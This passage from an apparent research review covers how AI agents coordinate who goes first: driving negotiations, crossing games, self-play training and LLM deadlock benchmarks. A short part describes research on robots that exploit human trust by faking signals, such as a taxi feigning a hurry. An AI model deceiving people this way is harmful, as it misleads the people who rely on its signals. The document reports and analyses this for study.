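Fair agents nearly always agreed, but in about a quarter of their agreements they left more than a fifth of the road unused, like two considerate drivers who each hold back for the other. Aggressive agents usually failed to agree, but when they did agree, they seldom wasted road.

Among the aggressive pairs that did agree, the side with less traffic tended to gain. Automated vehicles got about 5 percentage points more than their proportional share when they were in the minority and about 9 points less when they were in the majority.

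One failed negotiation shows how an opponent can exploit a concession. The automated side had 70 units of traffic and the human-driven side had 20. Over five rounds, the automated side lowered its public bid from 85% to 65%, but the human-driven side raised its bid from 30% to 50%, so the total stayed at 115%. The fallback gave them 78% and 22%, which the delay reduced to the equivalent of 51% and 15%. If the human-driven side had accepted the 15% left by the first bid, it would have done just as well, and the automated side would have received 85%.

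Information about traffic, including the fact that human drivers need larger safety gaps, sometimes made agreement harder. When only the human-driven side was fair, the agreement rate was 55% with this information and 70% without it, apparently because the agent used the larger gaps to justify asking for more. A true statement about need can prolong a dispute when each side decides for itself how much that need should count.

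The researchers' October paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), analyses what the agents wrote. It covers 1,080 negotiations, of which 750 ended in agreement. These totals match the November paper's, so the negotiations are apparently the same. The language model sorted every note and message into one of six attitudes, such as acknowledging the other side's point or pushing it to concede. An agent's private and public attitudes matched in only 44.5% of turns, although its private and public bids were often identical.

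Every failed negotiation and 2.7% of the successful ones included at least one "conflict escalation", which the researchers define as a dismissive or pushy message that the other side answers by raising its bid. Higher bids make agreement less likely almost by definition, so the finding doesn't show that rude messages caused the failures.

These agents were dividing something they could share in any proportion, over several rounds, with a fallback if they failed, whereas two cars at a narrow gap can't split the first turn. The difficulty of settling a contest between equals still applies to the cars. When both sides were aggressive and had the same amount of traffic, they agreed in 1 of 15 negotiations, compared with 42 of 120 when the amounts differed. The agents' bids were binding offers, since a side could end up with exactly what it had asked for, but their messages committed them to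 nothing. A message from one taxi to another that it was about to go wouldn't be binding either.

### When to believe "I will go first"

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. In the textbook game of chicken, a driver who plans to swerve still wants the other to swerve, so he will announce "I will go first" whatever he plans to do. The other driver learns nothing from the announcement and can ignore it.

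Cheap talk works better at the narrow gap described earlier. A car that plans to yield there loses 5 seconds if the other goes and 10 if both wait, so it wants the other to go and has no reason to pretend that it will claim. If only one car can send a message and the other believes it, the sender can say "I will go first" and the other will yield.

The trouble starts when both can send one. Suppose each car sends either "I will go" or "you go" at the same moment. If the messages differ, the cars do as they say. If the messages match, the cars fall back on the randomised equilibrium and lose *V* = 9.95 seconds each. Let *r* be the probability that the other car sends "I will go". A car's expected losses are:

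- if it sends "I will go": *Vr*
- if it sends "you go": 5*r* + *V*(1 − *r*)

These are equal when *r* = *V* / (2*V* − 5), or about 67%. The messages then differ in 44% of meetings. If the cars can try again after a tie, the same formula applies with the new value of *V*.

| Rounds of messages available | Chance of opening with "I will go" | Average loss for each car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.95 seconds |
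| 1 | 67% | 6.64 seconds |
| 2 | 80% | 5.33 seconds |
| 3 | 94% | 5.02 seconds |

Exchanging messages helps, even if each car acts only in its own interest. But with more rounds of messages, a tie matters less and each car insists more often, so the average loss never falls below 5 seconds. A car that gives way every time loses the same amount, while the average loss with a shared cue is 2.5 seconds. Messages would help more if the cars used them to establish a cue, for example by comparing arrival times, as long as neither car could gain by lying about when it arrived.

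"You go" is easier to believe than "I will go first" because the sender gives something up. Braking early or backing up can be convincing for the same reason. Both lose time, so an agent that meant to go first would have little reason to do either. A claim to go first becomes believable when it would be hard to take back, as when a player in sequential chicken has moved a box ahead or a car's bonnet is already in the gap.

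Edging forward takes very little effort, which makes it easy to abuse. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) considers people who assume that a robot is only pursuing its goal, not moving to influence them. A robot that plans around this assumption can take advantage of them. A taxi could fake a hurry, for example, but drivers who often met such taxis would probably learn to ignore the signal.

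Penalties can make a signal credible even when it takes no effort to send. A robotaxi company could record every "after you" its cars display and what each car did next, and a regulator could fine the company when the two didn't match. Without such checks, one company's false signals could make people distrust everyone's. Lee and colleagues cite a study finding that drivers in Malaysia, where turn signals are less reliable, focus more on how other cars move, while British drivers rely heavily on the signals.

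## Which training teaches an agent to give way well

An agent must learn what customs and signals mean before it can use them, and it must also learn when to claim and when to yield. Developers can teach this in four main ways, each of which assumes something different about the partners the agent will meet.

| Training | How the agent learns | What it assumes about future partners |
|---|---|---|
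| Copying people | It imitates recorded human decisions | They behave like the people in the recordings |
| Self-play | It practises with copies of itself | They follow much the same policy as the agent |
| Varied partners | It practises with a pool of different agents | They resemble somebody in the pool |
| Stated principles | Its designers tell it what a good encounter looks like | They judge a good encounter in the same way |

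Other-play belongs with self-play here because it changes only how the copies see the scene. Yang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these methods in July 2026. They used a single game to test copying, stated principles and, on a smaller scale, practice with varied partners.

### A crossing game for 96 people

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and the two approach the same point at right angles. The players press keys to speed up or slow down but cannot steer, and a crossing lasts about six seconds. Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to 50. Whoever gets across first gains 50 points. If they collide, the pedestrian scores −150 and the car −100.

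Players score better when they settle early who goes first. If one player accelerates for a second and crosses first while the other keeps a steady speed, they score about 83 and 50 respectively. If they collide, their combined score is −250.

The 96 participants played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. Starting positions and speeds varied, so sometimes the car had a head start, sometimes the pedestrian did, and sometimes neither did. The researchers sorted the 3,456 crossings between people by the pair's combined score.

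In the best crossings, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In mediocre ones, both accelerated at first and then one braked. In the worst crossings without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked before one passed.

### What good crossings have in common

The outcome of a good crossing soon became predictable. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the last second of movement and estimate the probability of each outcome: pedestrian first, car first or collision. They express the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

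entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃).

The entropy is 1.58 bits if the three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.54 bits if their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. The researchers add up the entropy over the crossing and treat a total below 5.27 as a sign of good coordination. Two players would reach that limit after 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty, about half the length of an average crossing.

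Good crossings also had one player pressing on and the other holding back. The researchers measure this by adding the players' social value orientations, which are angles that should total about 90 degrees. The sum falls below 90 when both race ahead and rises above it when both hold back. The researchers estimate each angle from how far and how fast the players have moved, so it describes their driving more than their feelings. The sum can also be 90 when neither player has claimed the right of way, because two players who both travel at the average speed have angles of about 45 degrees each.

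Finally, players tended to give way to whoever had the advantage. The player with a head start usually went first. From an even start, the car went first more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller penalty for a collision. An agent that learned this part of the principle would go ahead of pedestrians because a crash hurts them more, which contradicts the argument from injury.

### Giving the principles to language models

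Large language models respond too slowly to play this game live, so Yang and colleagues began with an open-loop test, in which the partner is a recording and can't react. They picked 6,924 moments from the human crossings and let a model control one player's speed for two seconds. The neural network then estimated how likely the model was to collide or to get across first. The table compares five models with the people they replaced.

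| Model | With no advice | With the three principles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | More likely to collide, no more likely to go first | Less likely to collide, about as likely to go first |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | More likely to collide and to go first | No more likely to collide, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Less likely to collide and to go first | Less likely to collide, with the smallest loss of first places under any instructions |

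The researchers also tried two simpler kinds of advice. Telling a model to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own barely changed what it did. Telling it to prioritize avoiding a collision over crossing made it safer, but it went first much less often than people did. Llama, for example, chose to brake 57% of the time, up from 39% without the advice.

Under the principles, the model was to do something decisive if total entropy passed 5.27, accelerate if both players were holding back early on, and brake if both were racing late on. It was also to use any head start, and later to be bolder as the car and more careful as the pedestrian. Unlike the other versions, the model also received running values for the entropy and the angles, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information.

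For live play, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to reproduce DeepSeek's decisions under each set of instructions. Another 24 people then played 72 crossings each against these networks, believing they were playing one another. The results below are scaled so that the average combined score of two people is 100.

| Instructions behind the agent | Combined score of agent and person |
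|---|---|
| No advice | 36–40 |
| Predict the partner's next move | 95 |
| Avoid risk | 128 |
| Three principles | 143 |

The agent with the principles scored nearly four times as much with its partners as the agent without advice, and 43% more than two people did together. But the plain instruction to avoid risk, which doesn't use entropy or angles, achieved much of this gain. Predicting the partner's next move had seemed almost useless in open-loop tests against recordings, but it more than doubled the combined score in live tests with people who could react.

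People did especially well with the agent that had the principles, averaging 68 points per crossing, compared with about 41 when they played each other. The agent averaged about 51, so it seems to have let its partners go first more often than it went first, or lost more points by changing speed to accommodate them.

### Why copying the best crossings failed

If good crossings share a pattern, an agent might learn it by imitation. Yang and colleagues trained one network on the decisions from all the human crossings and three others on progressively better selections of those crossings. These four networks and the four trained on DeepSeek's decisions then played one another, playing 1,000 games for each pairing and assignment of roles.

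None of the imitators did as well as the network with the principles, and the one that copied only the best crossings did worst of the four. In the best crossings, one player holds steady almost from the start, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of two players both accelerating and one of them backing down. An agent trained only on these crossings doesn't learn what to do when its partner also tries to go first. Keeping only the best crossings also left this imitator with fewer examples, and the researchers did not test how much that mattered.

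A learner driver can have the same problem. If she has only watched smooth merges, she may panic at the first driver who won't let her in.

### Why two copies need the advantage principle

The researchers also removed the principles one at a time. In tests against recordings, respect for the advantage contributed least to avoiding collisions, and in some combinations it added nothing. But when each network played a copy of itself, versions without this principle consistently scored lower.

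The other two principles give both players the same instruction. If both are holding back, both see angles that add up to nearly 180 degrees, and both accelerate. If total entropy passes the limit, both act decisively and may well do the same thing. Only the advantage principle gives them different instructions, and its cue is that one has a head start or is the car. Two identical taxis that meet head-on in the middle of a street have neither difference, so the principles would not settle which one gives way.

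### What the crossing game leaves out

A player who crashes in the game loses only points. Suppose a player controlling the car can get across first by accelerating for a second. Compared with holding steady, she gains 33 points if she succeeds and loses 150 if she collides. The gamble is worth taking unless the chance of a collision exceeds 18%, whereas the pedestrian at the street crossing described earlier should not accept a risk above one in 10,000. The researchers also gave participants a reason to compete by paying them according to their final ranking. An agent that gives way at the right moments in this game could take far too much risk on a street.

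The players were not quite strangers either, because each met the same two people 36 times, although without knowing which one was playing. Some groups did far better than others. The three players in one group averaged 61, 71 and 60 points against each other, while those in another averaged 26, 8 and 5, even though this second group averaged 39 against the program. Small groups may have developed their own habits, good or bad, over the session.

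All the participants were in one country, and earlier experiments by Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in different countries treat machines differently. Because the people in the live test thought they were playing humans, the results don't show whether they would have exploited an agent they knew to be a machine. The language models were small and chosen for speed, so larger models might do better without advice. No language model played a person directly, so the live scores are those of the networks that imitated DeepSeek.

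### Self-play on a large scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case that coordination can emerge from rewards for the task alone, at least among machines, though Yang and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The team, at Apple, trained a driving policy in simulation without any recordings of human drivers. The training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

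Their method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that earn more reward. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a simulated town, and one neural network controls them all. They earn reward for reaching their destinations and lose it for collisions, leaving their lanes or running red lights. The researchers vary the size of these rewards and penalties from one driver to the next, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No driver can see how another is rewarded, so each has to be ready for surprises. This makes the training more varied than ordinary self-play, although the drivers still share one network.

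The cars learned to take turns when lanes merged and to clear occasional gridlock. In one test, a blocked motorway forced several lanes into one. The cars crashed early in training, and after about 3 million kilometres, cars in the far lane still got through only some of the time. After about 90 million kilometres, all the cars got through reliably. In long simulations with copies of itself, all set to drive safely, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

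The policy also beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests. In one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. But the other cars in that test followed the paths of recorded human drivers at speeds set by a simple formula. This result shows that the policy can cope with drivers other than copies of itself, but not that it can predict when a person will give way.

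Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, studied what such drivers learn about priority. They trained a smaller policy in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines changed who went first in only one meeting. The cars had apparently learned to settle who goes first by something other than the law, and this works only as long as everyone has learned the same thing.

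The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of people waiting at a crossing. When someone was already walking across, it passed behind them in 71% of cases, stopped in 14%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. On another simulator, it sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars then braked and neither moved again.

Sisask and colleagues used a network a tenth the size of Apple's and trained it on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with about 9,500 for Apple's. A larger system with more practice might behave more consistently, but it wouldn't necessarily learn the law, because the rewards don't depend on who has priority.

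### Adding half an hour of human driving

A small amount of copying can steer self-play towards human habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a network to imitate a few human drivers. They then train a second network by self-play and penalise it for straying from the first:

total penalty = ordinary self-play penalty + *λ* × average difference from the imitator.

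The number *λ* sets how strongly training pushes the agent toward the human example. The imitator doesn't need to drive well, because self-play corrects its mistakes. In the table, "at-fault collisions" are those the agent caused when all the other road users were recordings of real people. The last column covers all collisions when the agent met copies of itself.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions with recorded people | Collisions with copies |
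|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with an imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut the collisions caused by the trained drivers by two thirds. The combined method also did better than imitating 52 days of human driving, though its cars left the road slightly more often than those trained by self-play alone. The combined method's cars kept longer distances, yielded more at junctions and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone.

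Agents do best with the kinds of partners they trained with. The imitators trained on 52 days of driving did much better with recorded people than with each other. They had never practised with partners who made the same small errors as they did. The reverse also holds to some extent, as self-play drivers trained without human data did better with copies of themselves than with recorded people.

Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that recorded drivers can't respond to the agent. If the agent takes a gap that a real driver would have given up, the recorded car keeps going and the test counts a collision. The low collision rates are therefore better evidence that an agent can fit in around people than that it can take its turn. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the combined method's rate of causing collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

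*SPACeR* (2025), which describes a related method that anchors self-play to a much larger model of human driving, likewise warns that drivers trained only on rewards may not coordinate safely with people. A half-hour sample also reflects the place it came from. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy from Boston to Singapore using maps and rough traffic figures, without recordings of how people drive there. Since Singapore drives on the left, the researchers mirrored its streets so that traffic kept right. Mirroring works for a well-known custom, but a map doesn't show who usually gives way on a narrow street.

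### Practice with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted an agent that can pass a stranger on either side, instead of insisting on the side it learned in self-play. Their method, fictitious co-play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different solutions.
2. Save each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, to represent partners of different skill.
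3. Freeze these 96 partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

A new agent trained with partners that can't adapt has to learn to adapt to them. Training a group of agents together is less effective because they tend to become alike.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make soup together and often block each other's way. With 114 human partners, the new agents delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitated people, and participants preferred them. The new agents also moved more, probably because they got stuck less often. One participant said other partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

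The agent needed the unskilled partners in training. When the researchers left out these earlier versions, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. An agent that practises only with experts doesn't learn to work with someone who stands still or wanders into its path, as people do.

At a narrow gap, the same training could produce an agent that is too cautious. Suppose it practises with cars from the two makers with opposite rules, so half of its partners claim the gap and half yield. If it had to choose before seeing them move, it would learn to yield every time, because a crash is so much worse than a delay. If it can watch its partner first, it can learn to go when the other car slows and wait when it doesn't. That works with partners that follow a fixed rule, but two agents trained this way might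 each wait for the other to act first.

Agents also have to train with varied partners and in varied layouts. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had two agents meet at either of two goals. Agents trained by fictitious co-play in one layout failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play in many layouts coped with the move but did worse with new partners. Varying both partners and layouts, and training the agent to predict what would happen next, roughly doubled the score in the hardest test, where the partner and the layout were both new. In the kitchen game, agents trained this way scored higher with 73 people than five other kinds of agent did.

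It is hard to know in advance which differences between practice partners will matter. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained by fictitious co-play did worse when the researchers generated the test partners by a different procedure. It proposes training with partners that have human limits on perception and movement, but has not yet tested the resulting agents with people. *ConventionPlay* (2026) pairs its practice partners with each other and uses their scores to infer which conventions they follow. A developer could use this method to check whether a large pool of partners contains different ways of giving way or many copies of the same one.

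Cooks who share a score also have no reason to compete over who goes first, but players in the crossing game do. Yang and colleagues used that game to combine varied training partners with their principles. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning against a pool of frozen imitators of people and language models. Both were rewarded for their own progress and score, and the second was also rewarded for low entropy and complementary angles. The second agent's estimated chance of a collision was about 5%, compared with 15% for the first. In a tournament of ten agents, it had the highest score both for itself and for the pair.

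The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because the second agent also got a reward for the pair's combined score and twice the penalty for collision risk. In the tournament, it mostly faced the same kinds of agent it had practised with, so the result is weaker evidence about how it would treat a stranger.

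## What happens when both strangers are machines

Many software agents now run on large language models that were not trained to give way. Two coding assistants from different companies, for example, may both need to edit the same file with no information about which should wait. Tests from late 2025 give little support to the idea that this problem will disappear as models improve, even though a language model can reason about what a stranger will do before it acts. Newer results are much better, at least when both agents are aiming for the same outcome.

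### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965, is a standard puzzle about programs that need the same resources. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, no forks remain, and each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. This is called deadlock, and it also happens when cars block each other by all driving halfway into a junction.

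In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put five copies of one language model in the philosophers' seats at each table. On every turn, a copy could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. If two copies reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy got it. A copy with both forks ate a meal, and its forks went back on the table. A run lasted up to 30 turns. It counted as a deadlock as soon as every copy held exactly one fork, even though one of them could still have put its fork down. Runs that stalled until time ran out also counted as deadlocks.

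| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Meals per run when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 13 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 14 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 13 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 8 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 4 | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 9 | 0% |

Players that chose at random deadlocked least often because they seldom all did the same thing. If five philosophers each toss a coin to pick a side, they all pick the same side only one time in 16, whereas five copies of a model that follow the same reasoning may do so every time. However, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate nearly 50% more meals than the random players. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2's deadlock rate is not clearly higher than the random players'.

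Acting in turn removed the deadlocks for most of the models, because each philosopher could see what the last one had done. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main exception. In its failed runs, the copies waited on about 36% of their turns, and philosophers held single forks until time ran out. Even without deadlock, not everybody ate. When GPT-5.2's copies acted in turn, the five of them averaged only three or four meals a run between them.

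### What ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often, changing one thing at a time while the philosophers still acted simultaneously.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.9 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.8 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 3.3 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 3.2 |
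| Advice to think about what the others will do | 5% | 3.5 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 1.7 |
| A fixed order: even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered ones the left | 0% | 4.4 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 3.3 |

With one round of messages, all five philosophers can announce the same plan at once and then have to act. With three rounds, they can see that their plans clash and change them. The copies followed their announced plans 76% of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the philosophers remember the last three or five turns made no detectable difference, presumably because the copies had much the same memories.

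The fixed order produced the most meals and needed no messages, but it works only if all the agents use the same one. Suppose one company's agents follow the order in the table and another's follow the reverse. If the odd-numbered philosophers come from the first company and the even-numbered ones from the second, all five reach for the left fork. The advice to wait at random doesn't have this weakness, but the philosophers ate much less when they followed it.

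Deadlock is less likely in a larger group because it occurs only if everyone chooses the same side. If ten philosophers each toss a coin to choose, this happens once in 512 times. With two philosophers and two forks, it happens half the time, so a meeting between two agents is the hardest case.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether a model deadlocks depends on the protocol, meaning the rules for acting and communicating, rather than on the model's capability, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They tested the messages and the advice only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under the same protocol. The experiment also involved no strangers, because every philosopher at a table was a copy of the same model.

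### Two agents in a tunnel

Hayler and colleagues paired different models in nine small games. They told each model that it would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. In most comparisons, each model wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt, and the programs then played each other.

In Narrow Tunnel, where two agents have to pass each other at a one-agent tile in the middle of a row of five, the quickest crossing takes six turns:

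1. Both agents step forward and stand on either side of the middle tile.
2. The agent from the right enters the middle tile while the other waits.
3. The agent from the right moves on to the tile where the other is waiting, which has room for both.
4. It reaches the far end, and the agent from the left enters the middle tile.
5. The agent from the left steps out of the middle tile.
6. It reaches its own end.

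This crossing scores −5. If both agents keep trying to enter the middle tile, or both keep waiting, they score −100, apparently because the game stops after 100 turns.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading left goes first, and described this rule as "natural". GPT-5.2 wrote one in which the agent heading right goes first, and predicted that other programs would independently use the same rule. When these two programs meet, both claim the middle tile if Claude's agent is heading left and GPT-5.2's is heading right. If they start at opposite ends instead, both yield.

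The averages below cover programs by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Partner in Narrow Tunnel | Average score | Failed crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The same program in both roles | −11.5 | 7% |
| A program that the same model wrote separately | −24.2 | 20% |
| A program by a different model | −21.8 | 17% |

DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for all the failures in the first row. The other four models wrote programs that crossed almost perfectly when paired with copies of themselves. But Claude Opus 4.5 didn't choose the same rule every time, and when Hayler and colleagues paired its separately written programs, two of the three pairs got stuck. A company that asked Claude twice for a driving program could have ended up with two fleets that blocked each other.

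Copies did better when they chose each move as they played. GPT-5.2 failed in one of 50 crossings with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed in none. These copies had an advantage over two identical cars that see mirror images of the same scene, because the game's description distinguishes left from right and each copy knew its role.

### A cat, a dog and a light

Cat & Dog is the pet game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice can end the game for 1 point, signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the pet from him. Bob then either guesses which pet it is, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops for half a point.

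In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. In Gemini's reasoning, neither code for the light was inherently better, but it aimed to avoid losing the 5 points. It chose "on" to mean "cat", on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the light as a warning and guessed "dog". It called this the natural convention and didn't consider stopping for half a point.

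Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. If he always guesses, the pair's expected score from signalling is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so Alice should signal only if *p* is above 75%. If the stranger is equally likely to use either code, signalling earns 0 points on average.

Programs scored 9.75 on average with themselves, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with a program by a different model. Strangers would have done better if Alice had ended every game at once. Many programs tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by ordering the words and matching the first signal to the first animal, but some put "on" first and others put "off" first. Even the alphabetical order of the animals depends on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

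More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, removed the wall more than 95% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever pet it saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and generally stronger model, did so in 6% to 11%. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when it reasoned briefly, but did so 74% of the time when it reasoned at length. GPT-5 mini scored lower when it reasoned more, because it more often came to assume that its partner shared its code.

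Telling the models that they were playing a copy of themselves didn't help. GPT-5.2 then almost stopped removing the wall, and it switched on the light for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

### Instructions that both sides share

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give all their agents the same short, general advice, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their version puts the idea behind other-play into a prompt, telling an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent should ask whether a different signal would have worked equally well, and whether the two players could have swapped roles.

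The definition worked very well in Cat & Dog. When programs by different models played together, their average score rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In a smaller test, four models chose their moves as they played, and every pairing scored 5 in every game. Examples of good play from other games did not have this effect.

In other games, the advice made agents too cautious. The results below are for Grok 4.1 Fast, which chose each move as it played with a copy of itself.

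| Game | Score without the definition | Score with it | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | −0.8 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar game | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |

In the ten-round game, players can learn a code from the results of the early rounds and then score 10 points in each later round. With the definition, they instead gave up points to take the safe option in every round.

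Brittle Bridge is the closest of these games to chicken. Two agents must cross a bridge that can carry both for only one turn. If both stay on it longer, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. Without the definition, the bridge collapsed in seven of 50 games. With it, 15 games counted as failures, but the average score is too high for any of them to have been a collapse. The agents stood at the edge, each waiting for the other to go first. The definition had replaced collapses with deadlocks, as a higher penalty for a crash does in chicken.

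The definition also fits Narrow Tunnel poorly. In every successful crossing, one agent goes first and the other could have gone first instead, so an agent that followed the advice literally would have to reject every fixed rule. The share of failed crossings between different models' programs fell from 17% to 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model propose changes to the definition, and kept the versions that helped separately written programs work together. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the original. It recommends actions that make sense under several readings of the situation and warns against actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the new version than with the original.

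### Newer models that test their own programs

Later in November 2026, Chirra and colleagues, a team that shares two members with the earlier one, reported much better results. They used newer models as coding agents, which can write a program, run it and revise it based on the results. Each agent had up to two hours per game to write a program that would do well with programs it had never seen, but it could test its program only with partners it had written itself. Each model worked on every game six times, from differently worded instructions. The finished programs then played without further help from the models.

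One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks earn 20 points for each correct dish and lose 20 for each wrong one. Only one cook can see which dish the customer wants. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button that shows the other the recipe but deducts 5 points. Other kitchens have no button, so the cooks have to develop a code as they play. Each cell below gives the agent's average score with its own partner, then its average with a partner from a separate run of the same method.

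| Method or model | Kitchen with a button | Kitchen without a button |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 140 / 104 | 149 / 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 132 / 130 | 76 / 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 137 / 116 | 111 / 53 |
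| GPT-5.5 | 137 / 101 | 127 / 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 116 / 82 | 54 / 8 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with a familiar one. The weaker models still beat the older methods in the kitchen with a button, but several had trouble without one. The ranking changed in a larger kitchen without a button, where GPT-5.5's programs averaged 195 with separately written partners, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 177.

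The leading models' programs also worked with each other. In every Overcooked V2 kitchen the researchers tested this way, pairs from different models scored higher than the best earlier method did when its partners came from its own separate runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. The same was true in Yokai, a card game in which players sort hidden cards by colour.

Some programs could change a code that wasn't working. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the informed cook puts down a marker, watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot, and uses that marker again only if the partner understood it. The partner can treat a change of marker halfway through a dish as a correction.

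Another of GPT-6 Astra's programs has its own rule for when two cooks block each other's way. Priority depends first on need, so a cook with a finished dish goes ahead of one with a raw ingredient, who goes ahead of one with an empty plate. If both carry the same kind of thing, the second cook yields, which is an arbitrary choice. A cook that yields steps into a side bay for a random four to six moves. A cook with priority also yields if the blockage lasts more than three moves. A partner's program might have the first cook yield instead, but the time limit and the random wait would still give the two a way to get past each other.

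### Why the newer results are better

The newer models account for part of the improvement. Chirra and colleagues also had three models write programs in a single attempt, as Hayler and colleagues had done. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten games.

Testing and revising also led to higher scores with separately written partners than a single attempt did in 25 of 30 comparisons. The table shows those scores for the kitchen without a button.

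| Model | Single attempt | After testing and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 155 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 155 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 8 |

Revision made GPT-5.6 Luna's programs worse with strangers, although their scores with their own partners rose from 26 to 54. The model had adapted its programs to themselves, the usual weakness of self-play. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided this in one run by writing practice strangers, including slow ones and ones that read signals differently. When some of these strangers couldn't understand the program's signals, the model changed the program to try another code if the pot stayed empty.

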